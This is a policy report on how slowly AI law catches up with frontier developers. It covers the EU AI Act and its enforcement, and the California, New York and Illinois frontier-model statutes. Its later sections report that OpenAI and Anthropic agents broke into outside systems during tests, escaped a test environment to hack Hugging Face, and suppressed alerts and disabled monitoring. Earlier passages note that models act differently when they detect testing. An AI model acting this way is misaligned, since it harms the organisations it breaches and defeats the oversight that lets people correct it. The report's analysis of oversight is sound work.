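# The pacing problem and how long internal governance remains the main constraint on AI developers

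## What the pacing problem is, and when a rule counts as binding

The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Legal scholars have described it in fields such as genetic testing, nanotechnology and online privacy, and they now apply it to artificial intelligence. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. These companies are called frontier developers, although each law that regulates them defines the group differently. Where no law covers what a frontier developer does with a model, people inside the company decide, under whatever policies, boards and committees it has set up. This arrangement is called internal governance. How long internal governance remains the main check on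 these companies depends largely on how far the law lags behind them.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays that later writers on the subject often cite. In his own chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that lawmakers write statutes as if circumstances will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to react. His example of such a statute is the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress set stricter and stricter requirements for areas with too much ozone, and tied them to the ozone standard then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the set of requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. Much of Marchant's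 evidence consists of examples like this and statements by experts in many fields that the law was behind. This evidence shows that lags happen, but not how long they usually last.

Faster lawmaking alone would not solve the pacing problem, because lawmakers lack the facts they need in a technology's early years. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harm is plain, people have built their work and investments around the technology, and changing it has become expensive and slow. Andrew Askland, in his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, used the term "lock in" for this late stage, when a technology is connected to so many other systems that significant change is difficult or impossible. Collingridge advised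 proceeding by trial and error, with flexible designs and many separate decision-makers, so that mistakes stay easy to correct.

### Why law is slow

Legislators need evidence about a harm before they can draft rules, and for AI that evidence arrives late. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. According to the report, evidence is scarce partly because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. It is also scarce because developers publish only some of what they know about their training data, problems during development and the results of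 internal tests. Developers also have in-house models that are more capable than any the public can use.

The next stage is drafting, where definitions cause much of the trouble. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'? (2026)* cites Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which stalled and never passed. Legal scholars had pointed out that the bill covered "high impact systems" but left the definition of that term to future regulations. A precise definition, however, can become outdated. Some governments decide which models need extra care by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computation while the model works on an answer. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make a threshold based on training a poor guide to what a model can do.

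Legislators then have to find time for a finished draft. They take up a small share of the problems before them, often after a disaster or a run of headlines, and may not return to a subject for decades. In 1958 the US Congress banned every food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals can cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that the law's text did not allow it. Congress did not change the law until 1996.

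Statutes often leave the details to an agency, which must then write rules that will survive a lawsuit. Each decade has added analyses, reviews and procedural steps, until some agencies avoid making rules at all, a problem administrative lawyers call "ossification." Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes agency lawyers who reshape or veto parts of a rule in anticipation of possible judicial review. He also cites Marchant's 2020 observation that existing agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and money to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, and so turn for guidance to experts from the industry they regulate. Litigation adds more years. In 2001, a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier, and the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry."

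Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for the news site Transformer, they explained that their own yearly report could not keep up with the field either, so they began to issue interim updates.

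*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI (2026)* stresses that law still changes as courts reinterpret old rules and legislatures amend them, without anyone designing a new system of rules. It concedes that AI systems very different from today's would bring the pacing problem back. Some delay is also useful, since people need stable rules to plan and a regulator may learn by waiting.

### Two objections

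Some critics object that the idea of a pacing problem rests on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops independently of society and that society can only react. They argue that technology cannot outpace the people who make and buy it, because companies build products for commercial reasons, customers decide whether to adopt them, and a society's capacity to adapt limits how fast any technology spreads.

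Much of that is right, and contributors to the 2011 volume by Marchant and colleagues agreed. Deborah Johnson described technological development as something people negotiate and can therefore influence early. Daniel Sarewitz complained that democratic procedures largely leave the pursuit of new technology alone. Both worried about timing without assuming that technology develops independently of people. The lag is between a company's schedule and a legislature's. People set both, and competition strongly influences the company's. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues observe. If people set the pace, it matters more who those people are and what could make them stop.

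The objection does expose an ambiguity in measurement. Regulatory lag is the time between when a capability or practice appears and when a binding rule covers it. The lag is longer if it is measured from when a laboratory first has a capability than from when the public has adopted a product. Either date can be reasonable, but a comparison between cases has to use the same one throughout or say where it changes.

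Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, accepts that law is slow but does not think the remedy is to speed it up. He argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write good rules for a new technology. The largest companies have the most to gain from shaping those rules and are organised enough to do it, so regulation tends to protect them from newcomers. Officials may enforce a specialised statute selectively, and ossification keeps bad rules in place. He would rely mostly on general law, such as negligence, fraud, contract and product liability, which judges can apply to a new technology once it has hurt someone. Until then, he thinks innovation should go ahead by default.

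His best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the US Congress passed in the 1980s against hacking. Prosecutors and companies later used its loose wording against conduct its drafters never considered, such as merely breaking a workplace computer policy. Federal courts disagreed about this use for decades. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a police officer did not violate the Act when he looked up a licence plate for private reasons, because he had permission to use the database.

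But the example also weakens Dickinson's case for relying on the courts, which took decades to repair the damage. General wording does not solve the problem either. Dickinson himself mentions the US Copyright Act of 1976, whose drafters tried to avoid naming technologies and were still unprepared for home video recorders and streaming. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses similarly argues that drafting techniques can treat existing technologies properly and still fail when technology changes. She would look to the wider set of legal institutions instead.

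Lawsuits also need a plaintiff who can trace the harm. Bengio and colleagues say this may be hard with AI because responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the people who use it, and much of what a developer knew about the risks is not public. But the deepest disagreement is about what a court can remedy. Dickinson's case for waiting is strong if a chatbot defames someone, because damages and a correction can repair much of the harm. It is weakest when the first mistake is permanent, as when a company publishes something dangerous and thousands of people copy it, because a judgment against the company does not remove the copies.

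Whichever side is right about whether new statutes are wise, the practical result for frontier developers is much the same. When legislators choose not to act, or act late, companies make more of the decisions themselves, subject to any existing law that applies to them.

### Three tests for a binding rule

People use "regulation" for a bill, a statute, an official guideline and a promise companies made at a summit. These have very different effects on what a developer may do next week. In this report, a rule counts as binding if it is in force, an authority has the power and staff to enforce it, and it applies to the decision at issue.

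A rule can enter into force years after the vote, and different parts of one law may start at different times. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots among other things, applies generally from 20 January 2027, with some provisions starting earlier. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, uses a somewhat looser standard for AI in robots and other machines. He counts the lag as over when an authority changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review or delivers funded help to the people affected, but not when it only issues public statements or holds preliminary consultations. An open review does not pass the test here, because a company under review can usually carry on.

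Enforcement requires an office that can demand documents, investigate and punish, with staff who understand what they read. The agencies Marchant describes, which lack authority, expertise or money, can do little to enforce their rules. A developer's lawyers may still advise compliance, and many firms will comply, but such a rule may not stop a company with strong reasons to go ahead.

The test of reach is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, its written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A typical framework contains "if-then" commitments, such as tightening security and restricting access if a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A company that publishes the policy on time has complied with the law. Unless the law also requires the company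 to follow the policy, or lets an authority block a release, the company still decides whether to release the model. Publication may still matter, because journalists, customers and employees can compare the company's conduct with its policy. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most of these risk-management efforts were still voluntary and that there was no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

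A rule can fail all these tests and still change behaviour. Marchant argued this about "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes and standards that no court enforces directly, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Stem cell researchers, for example, follow agreed standards because the leading journals will not publish them otherwise. Yet when he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI, about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that anyone kept the programme's promises. It is therefore useful to distinguish a binding rule from the operative constraint on a decision, which is whatever would in practice have stopped or changed the decision when it was made. This could be a statute, a board vote, a large customer or a chief executive's doubts.

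### The premise, and the questions for each case

If internal governance is often what actually constrains an AI developer, it matters who controls the company. Corporate form is the legal structure that determines who has control and whose interests the directors must serve. For example, a founder may hold enough votes to overrule every other shareholder, or a foundation or trust with a stated public purpose may appoint the board. People who compare AI developers often treat such differences as temporary because they assume that corporate form matters only until regulation binds.

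The premise has a sensible basis. A law that forbids a certain release applies equally to a founder-led company and one under a trust, so the regulator doesn't need to judge which has better intentions. But the premise holds only if the law will cover the decisions that owners and directors now make, and if the decisions they make in the meantime can still be changed when the law takes effect.

That second assumption fails when a choice is irreversible, meaning that later rules cannot undo its effects or that undoing them would be too disruptive or expensive. A company that offers a model through its own servers can restrict or withdraw it later, so a late rule can still have most of its effect. A company that publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Some choices fall between these two because they can be reversed in principle but are hard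 to reverse in practice. If hospitals and banks have built their systems on a model, an order to withdraw it would disrupt them all, and a regulator may hesitate to give one. This is Collingridge's late stage, and a company can reach it without making any decision that looked final at the time.

Three questions therefore apply to every case. The first is who could have stopped the decision on the day it was made. This must be a person or body with both the power to stop it and a realistic chance of using that power, so a regulator that could only have fined the company two years later doesn't count. The second is what the developer had already decided before any rule applied, since a law may arrive in time for the next model but too late to change the practices that shaped it. The third is whether anyone can still undo the decision without more expense or disruption than a government or company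 would accept.

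## The European Union's AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is the earliest broad law to cover frontier developers, but its first draft did not mention the general-purpose models they build. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use, so software for screening job applicants would carry heavy duties and a spam filter almost none. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single intended use. Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI.

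OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still working on the draft. Emborg reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. Legislators then added rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators were still disputing how to treat the most capable ones in the last weeks of talks in late 2023, and industry lobbyists argued for leaving such models out altogether. The institutions reached a deal that December. Smuha records in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

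Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Those dates fall 32 and 44 months after the release of ChatGPT. The power to fine came more than five years after the Act was first proposed.

Article 111(3) of the Act gives companies even longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes changes only to the neighbouring paragraphs of that article, so the 2027 date appears to stand. The later deadline matters less as time passes, because developers replace their leading models quickly and each new one has to comply from the start.

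### What the Act requires, and of which models

The Act places these duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Under Article 2, the company may be based anywhere. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

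Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Providers must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and document the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these companies), and protect the model against theft and tampering. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of relevant harms covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

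Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) to train it. The count is cumulative, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the training into stages. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and reported that only a handful of companies built such models.

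The provider calculates its model's training compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that the model is less capable than one would expect from that figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its benchmark performance and number of users.

Bengio and colleagues' warning that training computation may be a poor guide to capability applies directly to the Act's threshold. The drafters foresaw some of this difficulty, and Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission does so by delegated act, which avoids the full legislative procedure and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Emborg had recommended wide use of delegated acts as a remedy for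 the pacing problem, although she was writing about the Act's list of high-risk uses. She answered concerns about democratic control by arguing that Parliament and the Council can always take the power back.

The Commission can use this shortcut to change which models count as posing systemic risk, but not to add a new duty to Article 55. If a dangerous practice falls outside the existing duties, the EU must go back to ordinary legislation.

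### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify how often to test, which methods to use or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to answer such questions, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Separate guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover followed on 18 July, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Companies then had 15 days before the duties took effect.

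The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework that sets out levels of risk in advance, and give it to the AI Office. Before putting a model on the European market, the company must test it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report with its reasons. It must normally also bring in outside evaluators. The first incident report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

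Frontier developers had already adopted policies of this sort voluntarily, so much of the Code was familiar to them. But a company that departs from its own framework now has to explain itself to a regulator. The company still sets the level of risk it considers acceptable, though it must justify that level, and it can release a model without the AI Office's prior approval.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't sign must show other adequate means of compliance. The Commission's list in August 2025 had more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

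Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. By refusing, Meta gained the freedom to propose its own procedures but gave up a ready-made way to show that they were good enough.

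### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the rules. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Similar duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts moved from August 2027 to August 2028. According to Legal 500, legislators postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards arrive.

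The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date from which the Commission could impose fines. It added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, along with powers to inspect premises and impose recurring penalties. These systems include the chatbots that frontier developers run on their own models.

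Lawmakers agreed on the high-risk rules in 2023, then postponed their start date by 16 months shortly before it arrived. A statutory start date can change until it has passed, so estimates of regulatory lag should allow for postponements.

### The enforcement ladder

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's escalating powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can first issue a request for information, which demands documents and answers by a deadline. If these are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the company to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn.

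Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine without first taking every other enforcement step. Mondaq reads the Act as allowing a fine solely because a provider ignored a request for information or gave a misleading answer.

In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted that corrective orders would outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine. That is plausible for a company whose European customers depend on its model, although that dependence may also make a regulator hesitate to issue such an order.

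By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly taken only the first step, requesting information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is general-purpose AI). Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests earlier that week. In one set, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

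OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own, had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests in the preceding months. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies.

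A second round of questions followed on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained it to journalists in Lisbon. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, how many were in Europe and which models were involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests. Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts with requests for information and could also open investigations, which suggests that the "investigation" in October had not yet become a formal proceeding.

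### Applying the three tests

The duties apply to any model that reached the EU market after 2 August 2025. For the following year, though, the Commission could not enforce them because it had no power to fine. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, describes supervision during that period as very cooperative.

The legal power to enforce the rules has existed since August 2026, but the capacity to use it remains in doubt. The AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. The Commission can also learn from insiders,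 through an anonymous whistleblower channel, and from businesses that build on a model and suspect its provider of a breach. Members of the public cannot use the AI Office's general complaints tool to report breaches of the model duties.

The hardest question about the Act is how much of AI development it covers. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during testing, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't apply to them. If they are right, the Act doesn't cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

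There are three good replies to this reading, though none clearly covers a model that a company uses internally and never releases. First, one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret a law, limits the exemption to models used solely for research and similar work, and adds that the duties apply once such a model goes on the market. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a provider's duty to assess risk can extend to what happened in development. Third, the exemption does not obviously apply to a company that was testing a model it already sold. No court has yet ruled on the point, and the Commission has not publicly explained how it would answer the lawyers.

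When a company decides to release a new model, the Commission could in principle restrict it, but the company does not have to wait for permission. The AI Office was still reading the replies to its first requests eleven weeks after sending them. A developer can finish and release another model in that time. The Commission can act quickly only if it already understands the model, and for now it depends on the developer for most of that understanding.

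Even when a model runs on the company's own servers, a late restriction can stop Europeans from using it, but the company can still use it elsewhere.

### Does Europe already bind developers?

Many in Brussels think EU law already addresses the risks of advanced AI. In September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helps lead its work on AI, replied that the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also said a legal framework for the risks of advanced models was in place. Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți”* relayed both remarks from Politico.

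The companies' behaviour gives this view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine them. Virkkunen later confirmed that they had reported the incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. Both companies had their own reasons to appear cooperative, so it is impossible to know what they would have disclosed without the law. But a regulator that can demand answers and impose large fines for false ones does not have to rely on voluntary promises alone.

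An open letter to the EU's national leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, makes the opposing case. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy and safety, wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computation a company used and how its model performed in tests. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures, up to fines and removal from the market.

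The whole arrangement relies on self-declaration. The provider calculates whether its model crosses the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges whether the risk is acceptable and notices the incidents that it must report. Regulators commonly rely on companies' own paperwork, and the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to be truthful. This works less well when a company does not know the truth, because even honest answers can then mislead the regulator. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

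The letter's argument is stronger on this point. McNamara is right that the EU has required developers to assess their models, document what they find and answer questions about it. Whether it has also required them to stop is still unproven, because the Commission has not yet had to decide that a company's account was wrong and act on its own findings. To do that, it would need evidence the company had not supplied, and the test environments that could produce such evidence were still under construction in September.

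## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the EU's AI Act, so the rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California nearly adopted strict ones in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists SB 1047's most disputed provisions. Developers would have needed safety and cybersecurity protocols, and a way to shut a model down completely, before they began training it. They would also have had to undergo annual independent audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines would have reached 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

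Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and Newsom wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He asked a working group to study the options, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles based on "trust but verify."

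Wiener introduced his next bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. That process took about a year, while the EU took more than four years to get from its proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models. But SB 53 passed without the most contested provisions of Wiener's earlier bill. It has no shutdown requirement, no duties that must be met before training starts and no audit requirement.

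Legislators also weakened SB 53 before it passed. An analysis for the California Legislature records that they cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that mattered a great deal in 2026. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough," as quoted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

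New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, lost even more. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a company from releasing a model if the company itself determined that the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," according to MultiState. Fines would have reached $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole text with one that follows SB 53 closely, without the ban on release and with much lower fines. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

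Illinois restored the requirement for annual independent audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later.

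The lag in California was 37 months, measured from the release of ChatGPT, as in the European case. If the scheduled dates don't change, the lag will be 49 months in New York and 61 months for the Illinois audits.

### Who is covered

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As in the EU, the count includes later training such as fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

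A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold and have far fewer duties than a large developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework. The main penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would face no fine under those provisions.

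Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using the same core template. For frontier developers, this is a better description than the emerging patchwork of state laws described by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table compares the statutes as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

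| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
| Companies with full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and audits |
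| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Top penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to stop a release because the model is dangerous | None | None | None |

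New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer files its name, addresses, contacts and main owners, and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The requirement resembles a licence, but it involves no official judgement of the model's safety. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

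The state laws address internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. A large developer must explain how it manages the resulting risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default, but California's SB 53 lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

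### The company writes the rule

Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a company must describe in its safety framework how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it identifies dangerous capabilities, responds to them, reviews its safeguards before a release, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. The law does not prescribe a test, a threshold for danger or a level of acceptable risk.

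State law now requires a company to follow the framework it has written. If the framework promises to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing the model without them violates the law. Before 2026, a company that broke the same voluntary promise mainly risked criticism.

The legal duty still extends only as far as the developer's own commitments. Suppose one developer commits to outside testing before every release, and another commits only to consider it. If both release a model without outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. The attorney general can enforce more against the company that made the firmer commitment, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer wording next time.

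Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework without any official's approval. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore relax a commitment and release a model before it has to publish the change, although it must publish a report on its risk assessments by the time of release. Public criticism may discourage an embarrassing revision, but the company's executives and directors make the decision.

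The first public allegation of a breach depended on how to interpret OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI had not put the safeguards in place.

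OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. That may well be what OpenAI had always meant, but the company both wrote the rule and decided how it applied to the release. A court could reject that interpretation only if the attorney general sued, because SB 53 lets nobody else sue for civil penalties.

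New York may leave less room for this. Its law requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California's requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York also has a new office, DIGIT, to implement the Act, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026). DIGIT can write rules that require more reporting and publication, but the Act gives it no express power to reject a framework it considers too weak.

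The Illinois audits address a different weakness, that a company might publish a good framework and then ignore it. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. Its report covers any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor may recommend better procedures, but its task is to check compliance, so a company that follows a permissive framework can pass.

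### A million dollars

SB 53's top penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of $600 million against the larger developer. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computation could have led to a $10 million fine.

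These comparisons somewhat understate what a developer risks. The California cap applies to each violation, and one release could involve several. A finding that a company had broken its own safety promises might also worry customers and investors, or help people who sue it for other reasons. But if a few weeks' lead over a competitor is worth tens of millions of dollars, the fine alone is unlikely to change the decision.

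### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawmakers had this sort of event in mind when they wrote about loss of control and AI-driven cyberattacks. OpenAI disclosed the attack even though, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

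The reason appears to be the definition of a "critical safety incident." Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by a model acting on its own counts if harm results from a "catastrophic risk," defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company during a test can easily meet none of these conditions. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

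A later disclosure by OpenAI comes closer to the definition. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It is debatable whether that was deception that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services, the public might not know, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

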